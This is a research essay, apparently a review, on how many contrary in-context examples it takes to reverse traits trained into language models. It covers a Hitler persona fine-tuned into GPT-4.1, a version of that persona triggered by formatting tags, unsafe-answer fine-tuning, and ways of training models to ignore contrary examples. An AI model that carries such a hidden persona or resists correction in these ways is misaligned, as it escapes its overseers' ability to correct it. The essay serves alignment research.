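This affects any comparison of models at a fixed amount of training. Suppose a developer stops training when the small model's prior has shifted but the large model's has not. The small model then has a high D and the large model a low D, so contrary examples will reverse the large model sooner even if both learn from examples at the same rate.

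In the same transformers, longer examples improved learning efficiency most in the larger models, so size also had some effect on learning. Results from a single set of models therefore support both explanations.

There are reasons for caution about the result on depth. Arora and colleagues gave every model about the same amount of computation in its original training, so the models differed in how often they had seen the data as well as in size. The smallest made 80 passes through the data and the largest only 5. When the team instead gave all models the same number of passes, the smaller ones ended up poorly trained and the effect of size looked bigger, which the team regard as an exaggeration. They also used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for every size, and a different rate for each size might have changed the thresholds. Their largest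 model has about 600 times fewer parameters than a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The result is consistent with the experiment on invented grammars, where models of all sizes did equally well after fine-tuning. That experiment compared the best performance each model could reach, whereas the thresholds measure how much fine-tuning it takes to reach it.

A worked example shows how the explanations combine. The small model in the earlier table had D = 4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, and it flipped after 64 examples. Suppose that a larger model receives the same fine-tuning and flips after 16. With α unchanged, any of these settings would produce that count:

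| Explanation | D | γ | Trait with no examples | N\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster learning only | 4 | 1 | 98% | 16 |
| Shallower training only | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 16 |
| Some of each | 3 | 0.75 | 95% | 16 |

A few hundred answers to an empty prompt would distinguish the rows. The experiment would need one trait, one fine-tuning recipe and models of several sizes from the same family. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and Bigelow and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so neither study allows this comparison.

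Bigelow and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same personas. The 70-billion-parameter version began to answer in character after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. The paper's formula fitted the larger model as well as the smaller one, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities.

This is some of the best evidence that larger models flip sooner, but it doesn't show why. The examples had to overcome the ordinary assistant character, which Meta had trained into both versions. The 70-billion model may have learned more from each example, or Meta's training may have left it with a weaker preference for the assistant's answers. The fitted values of D, γ and α would help to decide between these explanations, but the appendices give only correlations, for Llama as well as for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A high correlation shows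 that some setting of the parameters describes each model, but it doesn't show which parameter changed with size.

### Models from different families

Berczi and colleagues gave facts about Hitler to three large, unrelated open models that they had not fine-tuned. The smallest, Llama 3.3 70B, adopted the persona fastest, which suggests that size isn't the main influence on how soon a model flips. It identified as Hitler in nearly all its answers after about 15 facts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B came next, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant.

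The numbers in the names give the approximate size in billions of parameters, so the smallest model flipped first and the largest last. With only three models, that order could easily be a coincidence, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models flipped sooner because they learn faster from context.

One could still defend the claim that larger models flip sooner by arguing that these totals are misleading. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS are mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each word. Alibaba gives about 3 billion active parameters for Qwen3-Next, and OpenAI gives about 5 billion for GPT-OSS 120B. Llama uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every word. Measured by active parameters, Llama is by far the largest of the three, so its quick response to examples fits the claim.

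The defence only partly works, because GPT-OSS has more active parameters than Qwen3-Next and still flipped later. It is also unclear whether to compare the models by active or total parameters. Active parameters would be the better measure if computation per word limits what a model can learn from examples, as it may. But the model also needs information about the character that the examples describe, and this can be stored anywhere in its weights, which would favour using total parameters.

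Two models of equal size can also have quite different evidence rates if their designs differ. Qwen3-Next replaces most of its standard attention layers, which let a model look back over its prompt, with a kind that needs less compute. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, an added "sleep" mechanism increases the number of parameters by less than 2%, yet the model learns more from the same amount of context than a version without it, and the advantage grows as the context gets longer.

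Which model is more resistant can depend on the persona. GPT-4.1 resisted some effects of the Hitler facts better than Llama did. But after a single example, it gave an evil Terminator's answers in about 44% of cases, while Llama gave them in only about 30% of cases after 32 examples.

Differences in *post-training*, the training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, may matter more than any of this. Lu and colleagues could study one form of post-training while holding model size fixed, because Google had trained each PaLM model further on tasks written as instructions, producing a second version called Flan-PaLM.

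When the labels were "foo" and "bar", this extra training helped the models learn from examples. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 9.6 percentage points higher than ordinary PaLM of the same size and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. But when the labels were swapped, the extra training made the models harder to flip. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Similarly, among the small models Krishna Kumar tested, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B moved further towards swapped labels than its instruction-trained version on six of the eight tasks.

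Flan-PaLM learned faster but flipped later, which complicates any attempt to correct a count by measuring how fast a model learns in general. If its higher γ also applied to the swapped labels, D must have risen by a larger factor than γ did. Alternatively, instruction training may have made the models better at learning new labels but less responsive to examples that contradict a word's usual meaning. Lu and colleagues leave both possibilities open, suggesting that the training may have given the models stronger expectations or made them rely more on the ones they had.

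Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most resistant of the newer models. Berczi's team used their *Personascope* method to test it, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on the characters of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. Haiku barely moved from its usual assistant character with up to 32 ordinary examples in its prompt, or 48 with markers, while GPT-4.1 and Llama took on the characters readily. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but Haiku is the smallest line of Claude models, so one could suppose that it simply learns more slowly.

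A further test makes that unlikely. Berczi, Kim and colleagues also told the models directly, in a *system prompt* (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation), to be one of the characters, so the models didn't have to infer anything from examples. Haiku's score for how firmly it kept to the persona was still only 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.96 for Llama. When told to be Voldemort, Haiku identified as him at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Haiku rarely refused to answer the questions about its identity, but it often answered them as itself.

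The team think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely cause of Haiku's resistance. Most of their scores rest on only eight samples per question, but the gap between Haiku and the other two models is too wide for sampling error to explain. They did not test how fast Haiku learns when no persona is involved. If Haiku learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" as quickly as Llama does, slow learning in general could not explain its resistance.

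## Does the count rise with training when the model stays the same?

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through fine-tuning. Two checkpoints from one run share their size, design and earlier training, so if both receive the same examples in the same format, any difference in their counts comes from the fine-tuning between them.

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues becomes simpler here. If the extra fine-tuning changed D and left γ and α alone, dividing one count by the other removes γ:

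N\*(later) / N\*(earlier) = (D(later) / D(earlier))^(1/(1−α))

If fine-tuning doesn't change γ and α, the checkpoint with the higher D has the higher count, however fast the model learns from its prompt. We don't yet know whether fine-tuning changes them.

### The second and fifth epochs

Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler and compared checkpoints from the training. After two epochs, the model gave Hitler's identity in 71% of its answers when the prompt contained no examples, and contrary examples recovered 68% of the alignment gap. After five epochs, it gave Hitler's identity in 99% of its answers, and contrary examples recovered only 14% of the gap. Each identity rate and each average alignment grade is based on 100 answers.

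The team's explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model's prior towards Hitler, at first by little enough for examples to overcome and later by too much. In one version of their post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, they write that later checkpoints "crystallise". In another, they write only that later checkpoints are harder to reverse.

The milder wording fits the figures better. "Crystallise" suggests that the later checkpoint responds less to each example, but a checkpoint with a higher D would seem to resist even if it responded just as much. The two identity rates correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6. The table below is an illustration, not an experimental result, and assumes that contrary examples lower both checkpoints' log-odds by the same amount.

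| Fall in log-odds | Hitler's identity, epoch 2 | Hitler's identity, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 99% |
| 1 | 47% | 97% |
| 2 | 25% | 93% |
| 3 | 11% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 2% | 40% |

A fall of 3 almost removes the persona from the earlier checkpoint but leaves it dominant in the later one. The examples shift both checkpoints equally, but someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that the later one had become more resistant to them. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a fall of 3 takes 9 examples. The earlier checkpoint would flip at the first example and the later one after about 21.

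### The ceiling

The calculation treats 99% as exact, but the 95% confidence interval for D at epoch 5 runs from 2.9 to 6.3, as noted earlier. At epoch 2, it runs from 0.5 to 1.3. The interval at epoch 5 is about four times as wide, even though both estimates are based on 100 answers.

This happens because a single answer changes the log-odds much more near the ends of the scale. Going from 71 matching answers out of 100 to 72 raises the log-odds by 0.05, while going from 98 to 99 raises them by 0.7. To estimate D to within half a unit, an experimenter needs about 75 answers when the true rate is 71% and about 1,550 when it is 99%.

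If all 100 answers match, the estimated log-odds are infinite. A common correction is to add half an answer to both the matching and non-matching counts, so that k matches out of n count as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use this correction to keep such results in their analysis. The corrected log-odds are finite, but for a perfect score they depend on the sample size. They are 5.3 with 100 answers and 7.6 with 1,000, even for the same model.

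### From identity to alignment

The recovery figures of 68% and 14% are for alignment, while the log-odds above are for identity. Whether the later checkpoint responded less depends on how one converts between the two measures.

The simplest conversion assumes that every answer comes from either the Hitler persona or the assistant, that each has a fixed average grade, and that the persona appears as often in answers about values as in answers about identity. The alignment gap is then proportional to the share of Hitler answers. If the log-odds of a Hitler answer fell by 3 at both checkpoints, 85% of the gap would be recovered at epoch 2 and 16% at epoch 5, about as steep a decline in recovery as the team found. Under the same assumptions, the team's figures imply that the log-odds fell by 2.1 at epoch 2 and 2.9 at epoch 5, so the later checkpoint would have responded slightly more. But because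 of the ceiling, the fall at epoch 5 could be anything from 1.4 to 4.5.

Two results give good reason to doubt this conversion. When Berczi and colleagues put the Hitler facts in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1, about 90% of its identity answers matched Hitler, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. The drop in alignment score also depends on the questions asked. The same kind of prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from about 92 to 53 on the team's five questions, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

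Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did the same on other subjects. They converted the rates to a probit scale, which resembles log-odds and turns a share into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). On this scale, the rate on one subject was close to a linear function of the rate on another, and longer training mostly moved a model along the line. For unsafe answers, though, the slope depended on the pair of subjects and sometimes on the model. From extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four.

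Suppose that Hitler's values follow his identity along such a line, with a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a line found by varying the fine-tuning also holds when examples in the prompt change the answers. On this line, a fall of 3 in the identity log-odds would recover 75% of the gap at epoch 2 and 35% at epoch 5. The team's figures would imply falls of 2.5 and 1.5, so the later checkpoint would have responded less. The team's figures could therefore count for or against hardening, depending on an assumption that the experiment did not test.

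Berczi's team also plotted identity against the number of contrary examples. Apart from an early rise in the first two epochs, those curves suit the question better because they need no conversion. But a comparison at epoch 5 would need far more than 100 answers per point.

### Does fine-tuning change only the starting point?

If fine-tuning changed only D, the count would rank checkpoints correctly, and the shape of the curves would matter less. Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning changes only D comes from Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Base and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the versions before and after Meta's instruction training. Here the trained trait is safe behaviour, and the contrary examples show unsafe behaviour.

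The team tested the models on harmful requests, three personality questionnaires and two multiple-choice tests of reasoning. For each dataset, they built 50 prompts with as many examples as would fit, and discarded the last tenth of the curve because many models perform worse near the limit of their prompt length. Instruction training lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behaviour on the harmful requests and all three questionnaires, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back.

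This supports a change in D, but it doesn't show that γ stayed the same. A model that learned half as much from each example would also reach the top of the curve with a long enough prompt. Except on the harmful requests, the Instruct version was better overall at learning from examples, so Meta's training had affected more than the prior. That training was also long and varied, so its effects may differ from those of a few epochs on 90 facts.

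In the small models that Arora's team trained on artificial sequences, heavy fine-tuning on one source also made the models worse at predicting sequences from the others. Those sequences serve as the contrary examples, so the damage lowers P+ in the formula for n\*. In the earlier worked example, a fall in P+ tripled the count with no change in the prior. A count that rises steeply late in training may therefore reflect damage to the alternative behaviour as well as a stronger preference for the trait.

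One could call that damage a kind of depth, since training has made the model partly forget how to be an ordinary assistant, and that makes it harder to turn back into one. But this damage differs from a strong preference, and answers to an empty prompt would not reveal it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) damaged the models' knowledge even of the source it was meant to favour. Arora and colleagues suggest this is probably because DPO trains a model to raise the probability of a favoured sequence only relative to another, so training can succeed while both probabilities fall. The amounts of data used for DPO were a tenth of those in the ordinary fine-tuning experiment.

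DPO also changed the shape of the learning curves. The Bayesian law's average error was 2.8% of the mean value before any fine-tuning, 7.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.5% after DPO. The three rival curves fitted slightly better at each stage, but their errors grew by about as much. The larger error makes it harder to attribute a change in the count to a particular term in the law, since the terms are meaningful only to the extent that the law fits the data.

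### Fine-tuning can weaken learning from examples

Other experiments measured directly whether fine-tuning affects a model's use of its prompt. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, derived the effect mathematically for a simplified transformer. The model sees pairs of inputs and outputs, infers the linear rule that connects them, and applies the rule to a new input. Fine-tuning then teaches it one rule, θ₀, using prompts without examples. The researchers also tested the opposite rule, −θ₀, which reverses the sign of every output, so examples of −θ₀ directly contradict the trained rule.

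Before fine-tuning, the model could learn either rule almost perfectly from a long enough prompt. When fine-tuning updated all the attention parameters, the model learned the rule θ₀ perfectly for empty prompts but lost the ability to learn from examples. In the derived solution, the part of the model that compares the new input with the examples is zero. The model stores θ₀ in its weights, applies it to every input in the prompt, and averages the results. This average tends to zero as the number of examples grows.

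Examples of −θ₀ would steadily weaken the trained answer, but the model would never adopt the opposite one. If reversal means adopting the opposite answer, N\* would therefore be infinite, though a researcher who tracked only the trait's decline might think the examples were working.

The outcome depends on which weights the training changes. When Lee and colleagues trained only the value matrix, which determines what information the model passes on from the prompt, the model kept nearly all of its ability to learn either rule. They saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training all its attention parameters to answer humanities questions without examples improved those answers but lowered its accuracy when the prompt contained seven examples. Training only the value matrix preserved that accuracy. They treat this result only as supporting evidence because their theory covers a much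 simpler model.

Responsiveness does not always fall steadily. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on invented news stories and asked them about the stories' implications. As the models learned to answer from their weights, they often became worse at answering when the story was also in the prompt. *New News* calls this decline the "curse of overexposure". It appeared in most training runs, and longer training often reversed it. The story in the prompt agreed with what the model had learned, so the decline can't be resistance to contrary evidence. If the same thing happens to traits, γ could fall between two checkpoints and recover by a third, and the count would rise and then fall.

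Instruction training can likewise have opposite effects at different stages. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models on prompts that contradicted facts they had learned earlier. The models relied on the prompt more at first during instruction training, and then less. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that fine-tuned models used information in the prompt less when the prompt had the usual chat format.

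Resistance to contrary examples may also depend on the kind of evidence they provide. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-trained models from three families rejected brief false statements in the prompt more often than their base versions did. When a coherent passage supported the false statement, the difference nearly disappeared, and both versions accepted it in at least 88% of cases. The contrary examples in the Hitler experiment are short and come with little support, so a later checkpoint might resist them but still yield to a fuller description of the assistant. This is a conjecture, because the paper tested false facts rather than personas. Instruction training also doesn't always increase resistance. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models were generally at least as easy to sway as instruction-trained ones, but the instruction-trained version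 of Qwen3-8B was clearly easier to sway than its base version.

More exposure may even make a learned rule easier to override. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled how strongly a model had learned a rule. The model held on to well-practised rules less firmly against evidence, the opposite of what earlier work suggested.

### Training a model to ignore examples

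A developer can also raise the count deliberately, for example by putting contrary examples in the training prompts and rewarding the model for showing the trait anyway. The model could learn to ignore the examples without the trait becoming any stronger in prompts without examples.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Contrast Matters* that models easily learn to ignore examples, even when nobody intends it. They fine-tuned four open models, mainly on translation, with up to five solved examples in each training prompt. In one version, they chose the examples at random, so most had little to do with the sentence to translate. To measure learning from the prompt, they added a paraphrase of the test sentence and its correct translation, then checked how closely the model's output followed that translation. This measure fell steadily during training, until the models relied almost entirely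 on their weights.

These models made worse use of closely related examples than models fine-tuned without examples, which were already worse at this than the original models. But when Malu and colleagues mixed related and unrelated examples in training, the ability stayed about the same or improved. Checkpoints can therefore differ in γ because of how their training prompts were constructed, regardless of how training affects the trait.

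The count could become very misleading. Suppose a model with D = 4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 flips after 16 contrary examples. If training to ignore examples lowers γ to 0.25 and leaves D unchanged, the model flips after 256 examples but still shows the trait in 98% of answers to an empty prompt. A direct instruction to drop the trait, or further fine-tuning against it, might work as well as before, because the resistance is specific to examples.

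### What a higher count supports

If a later checkpoint needs more contrary examples than an earlier one, the fine-tuning between them has made the trait harder to reverse *with those examples*, whatever the reason. Concluding that the model's preference for the trait has also grown requires knowing something about γ and α, but not necessarily their exact values.

The best estimates of D at epochs 2 and 5 of the Hitler experiment differ by a factor of five. Even the closest ends of their confidence intervals, 1.3 and 2.9, differ by a factor of more than two. If α stayed the same, the count would put the two checkpoints in the wrong order only if γ more than doubled between them. Most of the evidence on fine-tuning without examples suggests that γ falls instead, which would exaggerate the difference but not change the order.

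Late checkpoints are much harder to compare. Suppose two of them both have D = 5, which means each shows its trait in 99.3% of answers, and α is 0.5. If γ falls from 1 to 0.7 between them, the count rises from 25 to 51 with no change in the preference. An experimenter could not confirm from samples of 100 answers to an empty prompt that D had stayed the same, and so might easily mistake the doubled count for a deeper trait.

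## How far do prompt format and context length change the count?

Two checkpoints' counts are comparable only if both checkpoints receive the same examples in the same layout. Changing the layout can greatly change the same model's count, and in some layouts contrary examples strengthen the trait they were meant to reverse. Prompt length also has several effects, which are easy to confuse.

### Examples with and without the tag

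Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 to speak as Hitler only when the prompt contains certain formatting tags. Before the model saw any contrary examples, 60% of its answers matched Hitler's identity. Contrary examples cut this to 0% when they included the same tags, but raised it to 72% when they didn't.

Both sets of examples showed an ordinary assistant's answers. With tags, the persona flips within the range tested. Without them, it moves away from the crossing point, so there is no count to report.

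The fall is beyond doubt, but the rise is less certain because two samples of 100 answers would differ by 12 points or more about 7% of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same.

The team proposes that the model keeps separate beliefs about who is speaking in tagged and untagged text, and that untagged examples update only its beliefs about untagged text. This would explain why those examples fail to weaken the persona, but not why they would strengthen it. Suppose the model is choosing between two hypotheses: the speaker is Hitler in tagged text and an assistant elsewhere, or the speaker is an assistant throughout. An untagged assistant answer is equally probable under both, so it should not change their relative odds. If the rise is real, it may come from the training data, which mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged ordinary answers. A run of untagged ordinary answers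 followed by a tagged question looks much like that mixture.

A model can also learn from its prompt alone to switch personas depending on a tag. Berczi and colleagues gave a model they had not fine-tuned a prompt with equal numbers of tagged Hitler facts and untagged assistant answers. The model answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time, and its answers to untagged questions were closer to the assistant's. When they moved the tags to the assistant's answers, the pattern reversed.

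If the contrary examples use one prompt format and the test questions use another, the model may learn to be an assistant only in the format of the examples. The trait would then survive a large number of examples even if it was trained shallowly.

### The early rise

Layout can matter even without a gate. In the ungated Hitler model, 4 or 8 contrary examples made the first two checkpoints *more* likely to answer as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples' question-and-answer layout, which matched the fine-tuning data, brought out the persona until the content of the answers outweighed it.

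The formula of Bigelow and colleagues can't produce such a rise, because in it every contrary example counts against the trait. One way to allow for it is to add a term F for the effect of layout, which applies as soon as the prompt contains any examples:

Log-odds of the trained trait after N examples = D + F − γN^(1−α)

The table uses the second checkpoint's starting rate of 71%. The other values (γ and α both 0.5, F either 0 or 2) are invented.

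| Layout effect | 0 examples | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | N\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0 | 71% | 47% | 37% | 25% | 13% | 4% | 3 |
| F = 2 | 71% | 87% | 81% | 71% | 52% | 25% | 34 |

The layout term F multiplies the count by ten, although D, γ and α are the same in both rows. Testing the model with an empty prompt would not reveal this difference, because F has no effect until the prompt contains an example. A constant F is also consistent with Anil and colleagues' finding that changing the format mainly changes where a learning curve starts.

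A model that starts slightly below one half could rise above it and then fall back below. An experimenter who tested only 0 and 64 examples would miss both crossings.

Layout may not be the only cause of the rise. The questions in the contrary examples are about the speaker's life and appearance, as the training questions were, so their subject could also have brought out the persona. No rise was reported in later checkpoints, but the effect could still have been present. By the fifth epoch the persona appeared in 99% of answers, which left almost no room for an increase.

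### How a trait becomes tied to a layout

Fine-tuning examples usually share features, such as the same opening instruction or a format of one short question and one answer. The rules "always show the trait" and "show the trait when the prompt looks like this" then fit the data equally well, so which one the model learns depends on which parts of it the training happens to change.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins in answers to unrelated questions. For each behaviour they trained 15 copies of each model, each with a different system prompt, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. They then measured how much more often a behaviour appeared under the system prompt it was trained with than under the others.

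Some behaviours spread to nearly every prompt, while others appeared only under the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences all its answers, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes a local one.

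To test this, they measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the default prompt's before any fine-tuning. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour stayed tied to its training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. They also replaced some of the fine-tuned model's internal activations with those of the original model. This had more effect at the positions of the system prompt for narrow behaviours, and at the markers that open every assistant answer for broad ones.

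Earlier training can also change how much a behaviour depends on the prompt format. In one comparison, two models received identical fine-tuning. In one model, the rate of goblin mentions was 63.5 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under other prompts. The gap was only 4.8 points in the other model, which had first learned the same behaviour under the default prompt.

Contrary examples provide evidence against the trait, but they also change what the prompt looks like. If a trait was trained on single questions, sixteen earlier turns may weaken it whatever they contain, which makes F negative. If the examples resemble the training data, F is positive, as in the early rise. The count therefore partly measures how far the prompt has moved from the training layout.

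If depth means breadth, a trait confined to one prompt layout is shallower, and a low count is the right result. But the count measures breadth badly, because it tests only the layout that the contrary examples create. Testing the trait without examples under many different prompts, as Zhao and colleagues did, measures breadth directly. Their experiments varied only the system prompt, so it is still unclear how strongly a trait depends on the number of turns or the format of the examples.

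### The wording of the test questions

The test questions are also part of the format. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues found that several early results collapsed when they replaced leading questions with open ones.

| What the question tested | Leading wording | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| A gated model's account of itself as a "subordinate aide", after a request to step out of character | 0.80 | 0.00 |
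| Voldemort's justifications from within his own world | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Gated models' admissions that they were playing a part | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The drop from 0.95 to 0.45 is 3.1 in log-odds. If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, it takes about ten contrary examples to move a trait that far. The drop also crosses one half, so the same model could seem to need several examples under one wording and none under the other. These scores come from small samples, but sampling error can't plausibly explain differences this large.

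Rewording matters less when the meaning stays the same. Berczi and colleagues tried four system prompts that told GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort and to remain in character. Across the four, the score for how firmly the model held the persona ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the score for how far its values shifted ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. A fifth prompt, which said only that the model was Lord Voldemort, gave a slightly lower persona score of 0.85 but a much lower values score of 0.18.

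Small changes to the prompt may therefore have little effect on a count based on questions about identity but a larger effect on one based on questions about values. An experimenter can easily check this by measuring N\* with several wordings and reporting the range.

### Examples that lose force

Context length can affect the count in four ways. Later examples may add less evidence than earlier ones. The model may use a long prompt less effectively, whatever it contains. The order of the examples may matter. The *context window*, the most text a model can process at once, may fill up before the trait reverses.

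The discount exponent α describes how examples lose force as they accumulate. In most experiments the prompt also gets longer with every example, so a fitted α may include some effect of length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports a case where the length stays fixed. Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters read a text containing a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and then had to give the code. Some texts also contained statements that gave the river a different code.

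In texts of 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), one such contradiction lowered the log-probability of the right code by 1.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two lowered it by 2.24, three by 2.48, and six or more by 3.45. The first contradiction had the largest effect, and length can't explain why later ones had less, since every text was equally long. But these contradictions were between statements in a prompt, and a trait stored in the weights may respond differently.

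Adding examples to a prompt can keep having an effect even after the first thousand. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) gave models from one to more than 2,000 labelled examples of classification tasks. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and accuracy was still rising after 2,000. Four of the five tasks have at least 50 possible labels, so later examples often show labels that earlier ones did not. When a trait has only one alternative, later examples add less new information, so they may stop helping sooner.

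Bertsch and colleagues also offer an explanation that conflicts with the formula for N\*. They argue that models gain from long prompts mainly by finding the few examples most relevant to the question, and much less by combining all of them. On a set of banking questions, a single example chosen for its resemblance to the test question raised accuracy by 51.5 points over one chosen at random. With 1,500 examples the advantage was 4.9 points, presumably because a large random set nearly always contains something relevant.

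If contrary examples work in the same way, N\* depends on how many are needed before one resembles the test question. The exponent α would then describe the set of examples as much as the model. Two experimenters could correctly measure different values of α for the same model if they used different contrary examples.

### Does length alone do harm?

Findings from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether length itself makes models worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and irrelevant text in between. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the team masked the filler so the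 model could not attend to it.

The size of the loss varied widely between models and tasks. With up to 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the exam questions.

Liu disputes the masking result because masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. In Liu's retrieval task, masking neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Four of the five models performed almost perfectly with up to 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text. When the filler instead consisted of statements in the same form as the correct one, some of them contradicting it, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

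The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Length seems to do little damage to simple retrieval, such as looking up a code, which is easier than solving a problem. Liu also found that some kinds of filler can do a lot of damage to reasoning on exam questions. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% with neutral text, close to its 59.1% without filler, but only 36.0% with blank space.

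For most of the counts discussed so far, the prompts are too short for context length to matter much. A contrary example like the one about glasses takes roughly 40 tokens, so 32 of them take about 1,300. Length matters more when the count reaches the hundreds or each example is a long conversation.

Longer prompts could raise or lower the count, N\*. A model that uses long prompts poorly would get less from each contrary example, which would raise N\*. But if the fine-tuning used only short prompts, the trait may be weaker in long ones, which would lower N\*. Testing the trait after neutral text of the same length would help separate these effects.

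### Order and recency

The order of examples matters most when there are few of them. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples in a prompt changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. A count of 5 therefore depends more on the order than a count of 500, and needs to be averaged over more orderings.

Bertsch and colleagues found that placing all the examples of each label together made little difference in short prompts but lowered one model's accuracy by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples. Grouping therefore matters for experiments that mix contrary examples with neutral ones, but not for those that use only contrary examples, which form a single group.

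Recency could be a more serious problem. Suppose that the last example before the question moves the log-odds by 0.5, and that each earlier example has 90% of the effect of the one after it. The total effect can then never exceed 5, because older examples lose influence as new ones are added. A trait with D = 4 would flip after 16 examples, but one with D = 6 would never flip. Under the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, every trait eventually flips.

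These numbers are invented, but the difference can be tested by moving a block of ten contrary examples further from the question. The move should matter if examples have less effect because they are far away, but not much if they have less effect because they repeat what the model has already learned. Adding more examples can't separate these explanations, because it changes both the repetition and the distance.

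### When the window ends first

Some traits still dominate when the prompt has no room for more examples. Arora and colleagues discarded the last tenth of each curve, which kept them from mistaking a general decline in very long prompts for a change in behaviour. But a trait that would flip in that last tenth then appears not to flip at all.

In such cases the experiment gives only a lower bound. For instance, Berczi and colleagues used up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds to try to bring out new behaviour in models. They saw essentially no shift, so the count is known only to be more than 90.

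The largest D that can be reversed within a context window depends heavily on α. If 90% of a 128,000-token window is usable, it holds 576 examples of 200 tokens each. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, that is enough to flip any trait with D up to 24, far beyond what an experimenter could measure by sampling answers. With α = 0.75, the limit falls to D = 4.9, which corresponds to a trait that appears in 99.3% of answers. More examples would fit if they were shorter, but Arora and colleagues found that models learn less from each short example, so shortening them may gain little.

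Lower bounds can't be compared as if they were exact counts. Suppose five traits have counts of 6, 10, 14, more than 90 and more than 90. The median is 14, whatever the last two counts would have been. Treating them as exactly 90 gives an average of 42, but that figure depends mostly on how many examples fit in the context window. And if one model's trait survives 90 examples and another's survives 500, the second has the higher bound, but either could have the higher count.

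### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which further complicates the count. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 100 medical exchanges in its prompt, written as if the model had given the answers. The answers were all subtly harmful in one condition and all correct in another. The model had received no extra fine-tuning, so the trait under test was its ordinary good behaviour, and the harmful exchanges were the contrary examples.

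With reasoning switched on, the harmful examples hardly changed the answers. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, the rate of acceptable answers differed by 0.9 percentage points between the two conditions. The model also gave no harmful answers to the new medical questions it answered.

But it often failed to answer. With harmful examples, the model reasoned until it ran out of tokens on 55 of 790 test questions about its behaviour and on 46 of 240 medical questions. With correct examples, it answered all of them. (Kaplan also tested mixtures with 75% and 90% harmful answers. The harmful ones came first and the correct ones last, so recency may have weakened their effect, but this doesn't apply when all 100 are harmful.)

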